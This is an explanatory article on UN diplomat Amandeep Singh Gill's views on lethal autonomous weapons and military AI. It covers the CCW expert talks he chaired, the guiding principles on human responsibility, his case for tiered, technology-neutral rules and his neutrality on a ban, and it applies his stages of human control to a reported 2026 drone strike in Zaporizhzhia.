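# Amandeep Singh Gill's public views on autonomous weapons and military AI

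## Who is Amandeep Singh Gill, and what talks on autonomous weapons did he chair?

Amandeep Singh Gill (born 1968) is an Indian diplomat and trained engineer who chaired the first formal UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2017 and 2018. LAWS are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Gill has been the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology since 2022, with the title Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies since January 2025.

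Gill studied electronics and electrical communications in Chandigarh. He entered the diplomatic service in 1992, served in Tehran and Colombo, and came to specialise in disarmament. He worked at India's mission to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body in which states negotiate arms control treaties. He headed the disarmament and international security division in New Delhi from 2013 to 2016, then returned to Geneva as ambassador to the Conference until 2018. He also wrote a doctoral thesis at King's College London on "nuclear learning" in multilateral forums. As chair of the autonomous weapons talks, he likewise wanted delegations to understand the technology before they bargained over it. After the talks, he helped to lead the secretariat of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a UN advisory group. He then served as chief executive of the International Digital Health and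 AI Research Collaborative in Geneva before he became envoy in 2022.

### The weapons and the law

States have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). According to UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, weapons with rudimentary autonomous functions have existed for decades. A landmine, once armed, needs nobody to fire it. Loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until a target appears, date from the 1980s. An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI, since it can follow a pre-set sequence of actions. A broad definition therefore includes weapons that armies already own, though a narrow one may exclude every existing weapon.

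Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a day report for the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will, recorded wide disagreement among states at the first formal session. Norway had in mind a system that can search for, identify and engage targets with lethal force without human intervention. Britain wanted a much stricter definition, under which the system would have to understand high-level intent and choose its own course of action. France and Italy wanted to cover only future technology, Egypt thought existing systems could count too, and Israel considered it too early to define anything. Britain also held that a ban was premature until states had defined the weapons. Because the body needs everyone's agreement, the British and Israeli positions together meant that neither the definition nor the ban could come first, which Acheson called a catch-22. Egypt replied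 that states had banned blinding laser weapons without defining them beforehand.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds attackers whatever weapon they use. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out their duties in a volume of essays from UNODA (2017), for which Gill wrote the introduction. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects. They must judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

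These duties fall on people, and Davison argued that people cannot transfer them to a machine. His example was a mobile weapon that searches a wide area for a long time without supervision or a communications link. The commander who launches it will not know exactly where or when it will attack, so it is doubtful that he can make the judgements the law requires. On this argument, whether an autonomous weapon is lawful depends on what the people in charge can still know and decide.

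### A treaty that every member can block

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states negotiated in 1979 and 1980. Davis and Verbruggen's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes it as an umbrella treaty to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Not every member has accepted every protocol. The convention had 125 parties at the end of 2017.

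CCW members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. They need consensus to open negotiations and to agree on the wording of a new protocol, and they also needed it for the reports of the group that Gill chaired. Davis and Verbruggen found that many discussions within the convention had deadlocked, partly because of what they called the "exploitation" of these consensus-based methods.

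### From informal meetings to a formal group

Concern about autonomous weapons first reached the UN as a human rights matter, in a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. The same year, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. France chaired it in 2014, and Germany chaired two more in 2015 and 2016. According to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, only Israel and the United States explicitly left open the possibility of acquiring fully autonomous weapons early on, while Canada, France, Japan and Britain said they had no plans to do so. The German chair, Michael Biontino, prepared for the 2015 meeting with a "food-for-thought" paper, a non-binding outline of issues of the kind Gill would also use.

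In December 2016 the convention's Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017. Despite its name, the group's members are states, specifically all the parties to the CCW. Other states, international organisations, civil society and academics may also attend, according to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*.

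The Group lost half of its ten meeting days before it first met. Wareham (2017) recounts this in *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a ban and that she coordinated. The convention's president postponed the April session to August and then cancelled it, because members had not paid their dues. Brazil, which owed the vast majority of the debt, had paid nothing since 2010. It paid what it owed later in the year, and the Group met in Geneva from 13 to 17 November 2017, with 86 countries attending.

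### How Gill ran the talks

The Review Conference had put the characteristics and a working definition of LAWS first on the Group's agenda, but Gill set them aside. Earlier talks had stalled over the definition, and Davis and Verbruggen credit him with steering the Group towards a better shared understanding of the underlying issues instead. In a three-page food-for-thought paper dated 4 September 2017, he asked broad questions about the technology, its military uses, and the law and ethics. In the introduction to the UNODA volume, published the month the Group met, he wrote that the immediate aims were an accurate picture of the technology and its military applications, and a common understanding of concepts such as "meaningful human control". He left policy options for "the next stage".

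Four panels of invited experts took up much of the week, covering technology, military effects, law and ethics, and questions that cut across all three. Wareham reported that Gill tried to draw out the broader issues that emerging technologies raise, but that panellists and delegations kept returning to the weapons themselves. Members of the technology panel agreed that prohibiting LAWS would be unlikely to interfere with peaceful uses of AI, a point useful to supporters of a ban. On the Wednesday, sixteen delegations discussed the chair's paper. Acheson, who wanted far quicker action, thought the interactive format helpful because delegations could respond to each other's proposals.

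Gill tabled a draft report on the Thursday. Most states complained that it lacked ambition and urgency. He replied that "from a national perspective" he shared their disappointment, but that the draft could sharpen the focus of the following year's discussion. The Group adopted the report at about seven on Friday evening.

Gill later picked out two of its conclusions: that the CCW is the appropriate framework for the issue, and that IHL applies fully to the potential development and use of LAWS. In a December 2018 article in the UN Chronicle (United Nations, 2018), he called this "an important early assurance" but conceded that it did not settle whether states needed further rules. Delegations had agreed on the sentence about IHL but drew opposite conclusions from it. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland took it to mean that existing law already governs these weapons, while Brazil, Cuba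 and Pakistan held that the weapons could never comply with that law.

Disagreements of this kind went into a separate document, the chair's summary. In his article, Gill described it as a practical way to capture the diversity of views without blocking progress on the shorter conclusions. Only the conclusions need consensus, while the chair issues the summary on his own responsibility. A delegation whose position appears in the summary has less reason to fight for it in the agreed text, and it need not endorse the other positions recorded in the summary. However, the summary does not commit any delegation to anything.

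The Campaign called 2017 a "lost year". *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017) described the prospect of another year with the same mandate as frustrating for most states. In December, the convention's office-holders for 2018 announced that the next session would move from April to February, but in January, after checking whether rooms and money were available, Gill moved it back to April.

The Group met twice in 2018, from 9 to 13 April and from 27 to 31 August. It came back to the question of definition, though Gill now asked for a "characterization" of the weapons, a looser word. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) has four ways of going about it:

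- set aside the features that are irrelevant to the convention and collect those that are plainly relevant;
- build a master list of features and test each against technical, legal or political criteria;
- ask which decisions people hand over to the machine, and who answers for them;
- start from the consequences that states want or want to avoid.

His summary, annexed to the same report, lists nine rival descriptions of the weapons, and the agreed text does not choose among them. The agreed text does contain a shared view that technical features alone may not be enough to characterise LAWS, and that states need to consider the human role in the use of force. Gill counted this as a real gain, and it probably was, because a delegation that rejects every proposed definition of the machine can still discuss what its operator must be able to do.

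Much of the remaining work concerned that human part, ten guiding principles the Group adopted in August, and four policy options, including a binding treaty. The Group recommended meeting for ten more days in 2019, on almost the same terms. After two years under Gill, states had a common vocabulary and a set of principles but no mandate to negotiate.

### His case for the CCW

Gill defended the CCW as a forum in both the 2017 introduction and the UN Chronicle article, for much the same reasons. It is rooted in IHL, so it appealed to everyone who feared that autonomous weapons would erode that law. It seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian concern, which gave governments with very different views room to start talking. Its modular design lets states attach a protocol when a new weapon causes concern, without reopening the whole treaty. Its rules of procedure also let in civil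 society and other outside groups.

The strongest argument for the CCW is its membership. In the United Nations article, Gill named eleven countries with established or emerging AI capabilities, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, and noted that all belong to the CCW. Rules would not bind the likely makers of these weapons unless those states joined them.

Gill acknowledged that unpaid dues had put the 2017 meetings in doubt, and that companies developing the technology were hard to bring in, partly because they feared the stigma of association with killer robots. He also said the arms control community tended to see weapons "in discrete material terms", as objects an inspector can count, which fits software badly. He added that films about Iron Man and the Terminator did not help.

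Gill's list does not include the veto. He did write that multilateral forums by their nature need to build consensus patiently, which makes it harder for policy to keep pace with technology, but he treated this as a condition of the work and not as a defect of the CCW in particular. His best argument for the CCW is that the militarily important states are in it, but their membership is also a weakness, because under the treaty's rules any one of them can block the rest.

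The convention's most recent Review Conference, in November 2026, supports this point. It opened with a dispute over observers' rights, one of the features Gill had praised, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributed the delay to Russia. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reported that the conference ended on 20 November with a decision to continue drafting until 2028, but no agreement to negotiate a new protocol. In defence of Gill's choice, a treaty without the main military powers might have come sooner but constrained them less.

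### Three capacities

Gill has discussed autonomous weapons as a neutral chair, as an author in his own name, and as a UN official. The same statement can mean different things depending on his role.

As chair, he needed the agreement of governments that wanted a ban and governments that wanted no new rules. His statements from those two years are good evidence of what he thought they would all accept but weaker evidence of what he wanted, so the fact that he didn't endorse a ban then doesn't show whether he supported or opposed one. When he said he shared the disappointment "from a national perspective", he was briefly speaking as India's ambassador, a post he still held, rather than as chair. He signed the 2017 introduction as both ambassador and chair.

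The UN Chronicle article mostly belongs with Gill's writing as an author. He had left the chair and was free to argue, and the magazine carries a notice that it is not an official record. But by then he was helping to run a UN secretariat. He was also assessing his own work when he called the August 2018 outcome, which he had steered the Group towards, "a plus for the multilateral ethic".

Since 2022 Gill has worked for Secretary-General António Guterres, who has called for a prohibition of LAWS under international law since 2018. An envoy does not make separate policy on this question. If Gill calls for a prohibition as envoy, he is stating the Secretary-General's position, and readers cannot tell from that statement alone whether he reached the same view himself.

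## What danger did Gill see in military AI, and where must humans stay responsible?

Gill thought that popular images of killer robots drew attention to the wrong danger. During the Group's first session in November 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks to humanity's survival, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about homicidal drones, and it went viral. After the session, Gill told the press, "The robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge."

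Gill explained his objection in an August 2018 interview with The Verge, *Inside the United Nations’ effort to regulate autonomous killer robots*. He said that pictures of Terminators or of "drones going berserk" did not help an advanced conversation, and that "making policy out of fear is not a good idea". But he also said that being "cavalier about the risk" was no more helpful than being fearful or "paralyzed into inaction". His 2017 remark described who was in charge at the time, and he worried that this could change.

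### Losing control

Gill suggested that people think instead about "the loss of human control". He meant a system whose autonomy makes human supervision "hard to implement in practice". A commander who can't see what a weapon is doing, or can't reach it in time, has lost control in this sense, even if the machine has no aims of its own. In the interview, Gill named friendly fire and accidental hostilities between states as possible results on the battlefield. *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict*, Gill's 2020 article for the International Review of the Red Cross, added breaches of IHL, a new arms race and a lower threshold for the use of force.

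Gill spoke to The Verge as chair, but he wrote in his own name in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a 2019 essay for the journal Ethics & International Affairs. There he considered how far AI weapons differ from earlier ones. Cruise missiles and ships' defensive guns have delivered force remotely and automatically for decades. But older systems follow fixed rules, while a system that uses machine learning draws on its training data in ways its programmers can't always see. That makes its behaviour harder to supervise, and Gill thought the prospect of losing human control could eventually set AI weapons apart. He wrote that the legal duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution all presuppose some human reflection and control.

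Gill also took seriously armed forces' reasons for wanting these weapons. Planners have always looked for speed, accuracy and force that fits the objective, and politicians would like a war in which they risk only "mangled metal and fried computers". He described three benefits in *A New Arms Race and Global Stability*, an essay from the time of the coronavirus pandemic. AI can speed up attacks by combining data from many sources, it can watch more video feeds than people can, and machines may soon take over front-line combat roles. He thought commanders also had reasons to hesitate. Attackers can fool image-recognition software with doctored inputs, and officers who have seen sailors struggle with simple digital dashboards would be slow to trust a model they cannot understand.

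Gill linked the arms race in military AI to secrecy. During the Cold War, rivals could observe each other's nuclear tests and missile launches. They can't observe algorithms and training data in the same way, so each side has to guess, and Gill thought each was probably overestimating the other's military AI. He expected the competition to show first at sea, for example in submarine hunting and the defence of naval task forces.

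Some of these dangers would exist even if nobody ever lost control of a weapon. Drones would still keep their owners' soldiers out of danger, which makes war politically easier, and rivals would still race to build them. Human responsibility therefore mainly addresses unlawful harm and accidents. For the wider problem of stability, Gill looked to dialogue between rivals, agreed restraint, and political understandings among nuclear-armed states to keep AI decision aids separate from nuclear systems.

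### Weapons that could stabilise or destabilise

Gill's 2019 essay gives four examples of AI capabilities that could each make war more or less likely.

| Capability | How it could stabilise | How it could destabilise |
|---|---|---|
| AI in hypersonic glide vehicles, which are very fast manoeuvring missiles | Pierces missile defences and so restores deterrence | Undermines the strategic balance |
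| Swarms of autonomous drones | Defend naval groups that are exercising freedom of navigation | Help an attacker wear down an opponent's forward defences at sea |
| Computing close to the fighting | Makes distant forces less vulnerable to surprise attack | Makes a war harder to end |
| Autonomous weapons against human rebels | Bring order quickly to an ungoverned area | Serve as a justification for attacks on civilians and digital infrastructure |

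Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. A country with a very good missile shield might believe that it could attack first and survive the retaliation. That is why, as Gill recalled, the two superpowers prohibited nationwide missile defences by treaty during the Cold War. A glide vehicle that gets through a shield restores the threat of retaliation, but it is also useful for a surprise attack. Gill was more plainly worried about AI that tracks submarines. Submarines with nuclear missiles deter an attack because an enemy can't find them, and AI could make it easier to follow them out of port.

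These examples are hypothetical, and Gill gave no general test for telling which way a weapon will shift the balance. He expected states to adjust their answers as they learned from "less-than-catastrophic failures", which assumes the early failures will be survivable. His view of the stakes also varied. In 2019 he wrote that the security implications of LAWS could match or exceed those of the nuclear revolution, while in the later essay he treated digital technologies as one of many influences on the global balance of power.

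### Responsibility that stays with people

Gill's answer to the loss of control was that people stay responsible however much of the work a machine does. The Group made this one of the ten guiding principles that it adopted in August 2018. In plain words, the principles in the United Nations report are:

1. IHL applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS.
2. People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, throughout a weapon's life, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
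3. States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including by keeping them within a responsible human chain of command.
4. States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances.
5. States that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security, hacking, false data, proliferation and the risk that terrorists obtain them.
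6. Risk assessment and measures to reduce risk should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
7. States should consider how the technology could help to uphold the law.
8. Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
9. Talks and policies should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
10. The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue.

The Group added another principle in 2019, after Gill had left the chair. Under it, interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law, and the extent and quality of that interaction should depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Gill called this an important addition.

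The eighth principle is close to Gill's complaint about the Terminator, but also has a legal point. *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), which Richard Moyes wrote for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes scrutiny of weapons, gives an example. The rule on proportionality binds people, so opponents of LAWS who say the weapons can't apply it have already begun to transfer the duty to the machine.

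### The "sunrise slide"

Delegations had spent much of 2017 on the phrase "meaningful human control". According to Gill, the phrase was attractive because it seemed to offer compliance with international humanitarian law without negotiations on new rules. He saw it as problematic for the same reason, and because people interpreted it differently. As chair, he arranged the competing terms in a grid of verbs, adjectives and nouns, from which a delegation could assemble 192 phrases. In April 2018 he used a diagram known as the "sunrise slide" to turn the discussion to what people must do at each stage of a weapon's life. The diagram first showed four stages. Some delegations proposed others before and after them, and the Group's final version has stages numbered 0 to 5.

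The agreed text names the stages but gives little detail about who does what. Most of that detail is in the chair's summary, which is not binding. At stage 0, political direction, governments answer for their policy on weapons development and their decisions to buy. At stage 1, research and development, software developers write the algorithms, technical experts train the software, and engineers join it to the hardware. They answer for whether an operator will be able to control the weapon at all, since an operator can't use an abort function that the designers left out. At stage 2, testing, evaluation and certification, testers and legal reviewers must establish that forces can use the weapon lawfully, where feasible in all the situations they are likely to meet.

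Stage 3 covers deployment, training, and command and control, and commanders answer for the mission. In the summary, delegations held that people must set and adjust the weapon's task, decide when and where to use force, and keep a communications link to the weapon, even an intermittent one. In Stage 4, use and abort, operators must know the weapon, have good reason to think it suits its surroundings, and have enough reliable information to act lawfully. They must also be able to override it, at least while it selects and engages targets. Stage 5 is assessment after use, when investigators must be able to establish who was accountable. They may need records from the weapon that they can audit or explain.

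In his 2020 article, Gill asked how anyone could assign accountability with "so many fingers on the digital trigger". The slide partly answers this question by listing the stages at which humans exercise control. Supporters of the approach argued that spreading control over many stages does not dilute responsibility, since accountability applies at every stage.

Gill then based a scheme of regulation on the slide. National rules could cover every stage, while international norms and industry standards might cover fewer. He recognised that this could seem to exclude international law from laboratories and test ranges, but replied that the three kinds of rules were "sliding doors" and that states had already taken the international duty to review weapons into their domestic practice. He wanted states to treat the eleven principles as core norms and to supplement them with practical understandings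 on weapons reviews and the quality of the human-machine interface. The understandings would also cover software that only advises commanders, because its advice can widen or intensify a conflict. Regular discussion of the technology would keep the measures up to date. He thought accountability would also depend on national or industry audits of design methods, training data and test results. Each state would apply the scheme itself, under peer pressure as states shared their experience in Geneva.

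### An air-defence gun

When The Verge asked Gill what a lethal autonomous weapon was, he cited the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM), a radar-guided gun that the United States had deployed in Iraq to shoot down incoming projectiles. He said that it responds autonomously but that people exercise "a degree of human control", and that the Group had discussed how meaningful this control was.

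The system needs automation because a crew could not aim at a mortar bomb in flight quickly enough. Operators supervise it and can intervene. People also have a good deal of control earlier, when they test the gun, train the crew and decide which base to protect. The gun is meant to hit projectiles, so its software doesn't have to tell a civilian from a soldier. If it fired at a friendly aircraft, investigators would have fairly few people to question.

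C-RAM fits awkwardly with Gill's later advice, though. In his essay on the arms race, he urged states to identify and avoid situations in which fighting moves too fast for people to supervise it effectively. He called for a "gift of time", a phrase he took from Jonathan Schell's book on abolishing nuclear weapons, but a C-RAM crew has only a few seconds to react. The crew and its commanders arguably did most of their supervising beforehand, when they chose the place and the kind of target, though defenders of much less constrained weapons can make the same argument.

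The United Nations report includes such a weapon, an anti-tank artillery system that a delegation presented in 2018. People choose the target area, but nobody can stop the shell's two submunitions after their release. Each one scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, and destroys itself if it finds no target. The system had been in service for fifteen years, and two states had approved it in legal reviews. Those states, then, accepted having no person at stage 4 when people had narrowed the area and the kind of target tightly enough beforehand, though how tight the limits must be remains an open question.

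### What the principles leave unsettled

The guiding principles don't settle that question. Article 36 found most of them too general to help. No state had denied that IHL applied, so affirming it added nothing. The 2019 principle on human-machine interaction was useful only as a "placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". Its phrase "operational context" could mean the circumstances of a particular attack, or merely that forces will use the weapon at sea. Moyes also noted that the principles refer to the Group's continuing work, so states had no grounds for treating them as a finished policy.

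His sharpest criticism concerns responsibility. An army can authorise a weapon with so much freedom that its commander is formally accountable for results he could not reasonably have controlled. If the army then spreads responsibility across procurement, testing and command, nobody may end up responsible. The claim that accountability runs through every stage describes what ought to happen, but it doesn't establish who is accountable when each person did an acceptable job and civilians still died.

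The principles are also not legally binding. Some restate duties that already bind states, such as compliance with IHL, but the newer material on the human-machine interface has no legal force. That will not change soon, because the November 2026 Review Conference did not open negotiations, which the ICRC (2026) regretted. Gill had conceded that principles "might not be enough" without links to practice and accountability, and called this criticism valid. He argued that states could accumulate agreements on principles before they settled on the form of a final deal. That argument was reasonable in 2020 but is weaker after six more years without a mandate to negotiate.

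### A drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

The six stages can be applied to a reported attack in Ukraine, though this illustration is not Gill's own analysis. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that an autonomous AI system had guided the drone. In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, a report for the news organisation Semafor, Ruberry (2026) wrote that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

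Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarised evidence that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside. Experts who examined the code said it showed what kinds of targets developers had trained the drone to recognise. Operators apparently programmed the drone to fly to a particular site, where the software picked a target, such as propane tanks. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target. The deaths may therefore have resulted from bad navigation rather than a bad choice of target.

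The account depends on Ukrainian officials, experts and investigators, who belong to one side of the war. Reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed. Ukraine has also tested autonomous weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, described an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets.

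In Zaporizhzhia, responsibility is clearest at stage 3. If the reports are right, people chose a petrol station in a city and sent drones there that they could not recall, so before launch they had to make the judgements that IHL requires. Officials at stage 0 would answer for allowing the trials, which Ukraine says had gone on in Zaporizhzhia since May. Developers at stage 1 would answer for the target training and the lack of a link to an operator, and testers at stage 2 for letting forces use an experimental weapon over a populated area. Stage 5 went unusually well because, by luck, the computer was not encrypted and Ukrainian experts could read its terrain images and code. They could not learn from these alone who had approved the attack.

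Criminal guilt is harder to establish than this list suggests. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", while international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. He thought prosecutors were unlikely to pursue a commander for unforeseeable deaths that occurred after contact with the weapon had ended. That argument is stronger for a drone that searches open country than for one aimed at a petrol station, where civilian deaths are easy to foresee. He also objected that the Group's 2026 draft text put no responsibility on the companies that build such systems.

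At stage 4, the duty to call off an unlawful attack still applied, but no operator could see what was happening or stop the drone. The principles offer little help here, because in 2018 the Group agreed that human responsibility could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation only "to the extent possible or feasible". Whoever built the drone without an antenna had made intervention impossible.

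## What kind of rules did Gill favour, and what did he say about a ban?

Gill wanted general rules that would survive changes in technology and that governments and companies would apply alongside international bodies. He thought binding international rules would eventually be necessary, but he wanted to start with principles and engineering standards. In his statements as chair and his writing up to 2020, he neither called for a ban on LAWS nor argued against one.

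### Why software is harder to control than plutonium

In *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict* (2020), Gill drew on his years in nuclear diplomacy to explain why digital technology is so hard to regulate. A tank or a ballistic missile is a weapon in any context, but software is a weapon only in some. Police can follow a terrorist plot with the same malware that an attacker uses against a power grid. People can also copy a program endlessly, adapt it and build it into machines. A list of forbidden programs would therefore restrict legitimate users and fail to cover new versions.

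Nuclear weapons also have choke points. A country that wants a bomb must enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent fuel, and inspectors can watch the few plants that do either. Gill saw no comparable choke points in digital technology. In a footnote, he granted that research funding, certain datasets and computing capacity could be choke points for LAWS in theory, but he found practical ways to prevent their military use "impossible to envision".

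Export controls on AI chips have weakened this claim, but only slightly for weapons. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which it could do because very few companies can make them. Such controls can limit the training of the largest models, but a weapon needs far less computing capacity. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia carried Nvidia minicomputers, although Western governments had been restricting electronics exports to Russia since 2022. A small processor that can recognise a propane tank is also useful in a factory or on a farm, and it is easy to smuggle.

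In 2018 Gill was less pessimistic, telling The Verge that governments had managed earlier off-the-shelf technologies through export controls, treaties and work with industry, and that AI was "perhaps not so different". By 2020 he was saying that export controls aimed at rivals' digital companies added to mistrust. The chip restrictions are controls of that kind. One side imposes them on another, and they don't commit countries that already have the chips to limiting their own weapons.

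Nuclear arsenals are also easier to compare. Cold War rivals could count missiles and write the numbers into treaties, but counting cyber weapons reveals little because their effects depend so heavily on circumstances. This argument fits cyber weapons, the other subject of Gill's article, better than LAWS, because an inspector can count drones. But two drones may differ only in their software, and an update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous. In his 2019 essay, Gill described lethal autonomy as the spread of AI through weapons in general, which leaves no separate class of objects to count. Inspectors would have to check training data and algorithms, though he added that AI could make traditional verification much cheaper.

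### Slow forums and absent experts

Gill also argued that the bodies that make the rules move more slowly than the technology, which he reckoned shifted about every six months. Most of these bodies meet once a year, for a few days to a few weeks. They take many years to negotiate a treaty and often review it only every five years. The Group itself had no more than ten meeting days a year from 2017 to 2019.

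The people who understand the technology best are also missing from arms control forums, which are for states. Private companies employ the leading specialists and own much of the intellectual property. Gill recalled that, in his experience of the Conference on Disarmament and the UN Disarmament Commission from 2010 to 2017, delegates never interacted with industry. There was a little more contact at the CCW in 2017 and 2018, when companies took part in side events. Diplomats also often arrive without having consulted the several ministries at home that deal with digital technology.

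### Technology-neutral rules

Gill concluded that rules on LAWS should be technology-neutral. He told The Verge that a change in technology should not force states to revise the rules fundamentally, but that implementation had to keep up with technical developments. For example, a ban on weapons that use neural networks would become useless once engineers found another method, but a rule that a commander must be able to call off an attack would still apply. The means of complying with that rule might change, from a radio link to a time limit or a smaller search area, and would need continuing review. Gill proposed regular technology discussions at the CCW for this purpose, with a formal place for technologists and companies.

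He was sceptical of technical definitions for the same reason. In his December 2018 article for the magazine UN Chronicle, he welcomed delegations' move away from "the elusive silver bullet of a technical bright line" between new weapons of concern and those that existing law can handle. In April 2018 the Group had tried what he called a "LEGO exercise", in which delegations stacked up possible attributes of LAWS without choosing among them. Gill thought choosing early could have excluded ways of building such weapons that engineers had not yet developed. He also knew that countries sometimes seek definitions that exempt their own weapons, and he suspected that some delegates were thinking of the CCW's failed 2011 negotiations on cluster munitions.

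The United Nations report on the 2018 session supports his point about the technical difficulty. It describes autonomy as a spectrum, and a single weapon may have a lot of autonomy in navigation and very little in choosing targets. Anyone setting a threshold by technical criteria alone would have to decide which function counts.

A drawback of neutral rules is that governments can agree on their general wording while interpreting it differently, as they did in 2017 when they affirmed that IHL applies to LAWS.

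### Tiered governance

Gill didn't expect treaties to do all the work. He told The Verge that governing these technologies only through treaties, without regard to what national governments and industry did, would have a poor chance of success. His alternative, tiered governance, gives each level its own work:

- International bodies agree on common principles, settle how international law applies and develop new international norms.
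- National governments turn those norms into domestic law and practice, and review weapons before their forces use them.
- Companies and engineers write technical standards, beginning with a shared vocabulary for assessing risks, and build safety and reliability into their designs.

The levels are supposed to move together. Gill gave a fuller division of labour for cyber security, where industry would write most of the standards for robust software and for reporting vulnerabilities, with governments as observers. Governments would implement norms on tracing attacks through national law, and the question of how international law applies would stay with intergovernmental bodies. (Tiered governance is different from the "two-tier approach", a proposed treaty design that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.)

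The weapons reviews in Gill's scheme would be a kind of ban, because states would use them to "rule out those systems which cannot comply" with international law. He relied on peer pressure to make states review their weapons honestly, but that works only if other states can see the reviews. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations report, states had made only a limited number of reviews public, so delegations found their quality hard to assess. Some delegations also worried that verifying the reviews could interfere in a state's national affairs.

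### Principles first, binding rules "eventually"

In the 2019 essay, Gill wrote that binding norms "will eventually be necessary" to manage AI's effects on international security, but that principles and standards were a good start. He gave three reasons for starting with them. Governments distrusted one another and saw multilateral negotiations at best as opportunities for "lawfare", the use of law as a weapon against rivals. Principles could influence engineers before any regulator clearly had authority over their work. And he expected "no quick fixes", because armies had strong reasons to want the technology and could make a persuasive case for much of it.

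He also wanted informal dialogues, some with officials present and some without, where countries could compare how they test and use AI. They might also pool data, or leave it with a trusted third party, to work on shared problems. As a precedent, he cited the political scientist Joseph Nye's account of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Americans deliberately let the Soviets learn of the idea in an informal dialogue, because both sides were safer if both had the locks. Safety measures for autonomous weapons could spread in the same way, at least where a country gains from its rival's caution, but a rival has less reason to copy a restraint if doing so means giving up a military advantage.

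Gill went further in 2020, writing that forums should put less emphasis on treaties and use a flexible mix of legal, political and technical norms. He said this did not mean choosing between principles and binding measures, since "the former can lead to the latter", and he would have kept intrusive inspections where the stakes were very high. He hoped the CCW's 2021 Review Conference would adopt his scheme, but it did not. He never said how long it might take to reach binding rules, or what would show that the time for them had come.

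### The four options of 2018

The Group's August 2018 report has four policy options:

1. A legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations on LAWS.
2. A political declaration, which would not be legally binding, on human control and accountability, with provisions for transparency and technology review.
3. Further work on the human-machine interface and on existing legal obligations, through practical measures, shared best practices and weapons reviews.
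4. No further legal measures, because IHL already applies in full.

Gill later called the last of these the "do-nothing" approach. Delegations felt that the options were not necessarily mutually exclusive, and some saw a political declaration as an interim step towards a new protocol. Several wanted a moratorium on development. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument that would ensure "meaningful human control" over a weapon's critical functions. Germany proposed a milder mandate to agree on options for an outcome document, but the Group recommended neither mandate.

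In the United Nations article, Gill wrote that states could build any of the four options from the guiding principles and the Group's other shared understandings. That made the principles easy to adopt, but it didn't move states towards a treaty, because a government that wanted option four could accept all ten principles without going any further.

### His statements on a ban

In August 2018, The Verge asked Gill whether he saw a ban as a possibility or a likelihood. He replied that the CCW allows states to ban weapons in advance, to accept them but forbid some uses, or to require exchanges of information and warnings. A ban on LAWS was therefore "one of the possibilities among the options", but there was "no consensus on any option". He added, "As chair, I don't have a view on what option states should take." His job was to make sure the discussion could support whatever states decided.

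Gill was equally careful with reporters when the August session opened. In *Experts assemble for UN-hosted meeting on 'killer robots'*, Keaten (2018) reported for the Associated Press that Gill described one camp of countries that wanted a legal ban, another that wanted a non-binding political agreement, and a third that wanted no change. Gill didn't side with any of them. He said the Group was getting closer to agreement on guiding principles, which was "not an insignificant outcome".

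His caution suited talks in which states disagreed about a ban. In her report on the April 2018 session, Wareham counted 26 states that wanted one, including China, which wanted to prohibit the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States explicitly rejected negotiations on new law. Wareham did not list India, Gill's own country, in either group.

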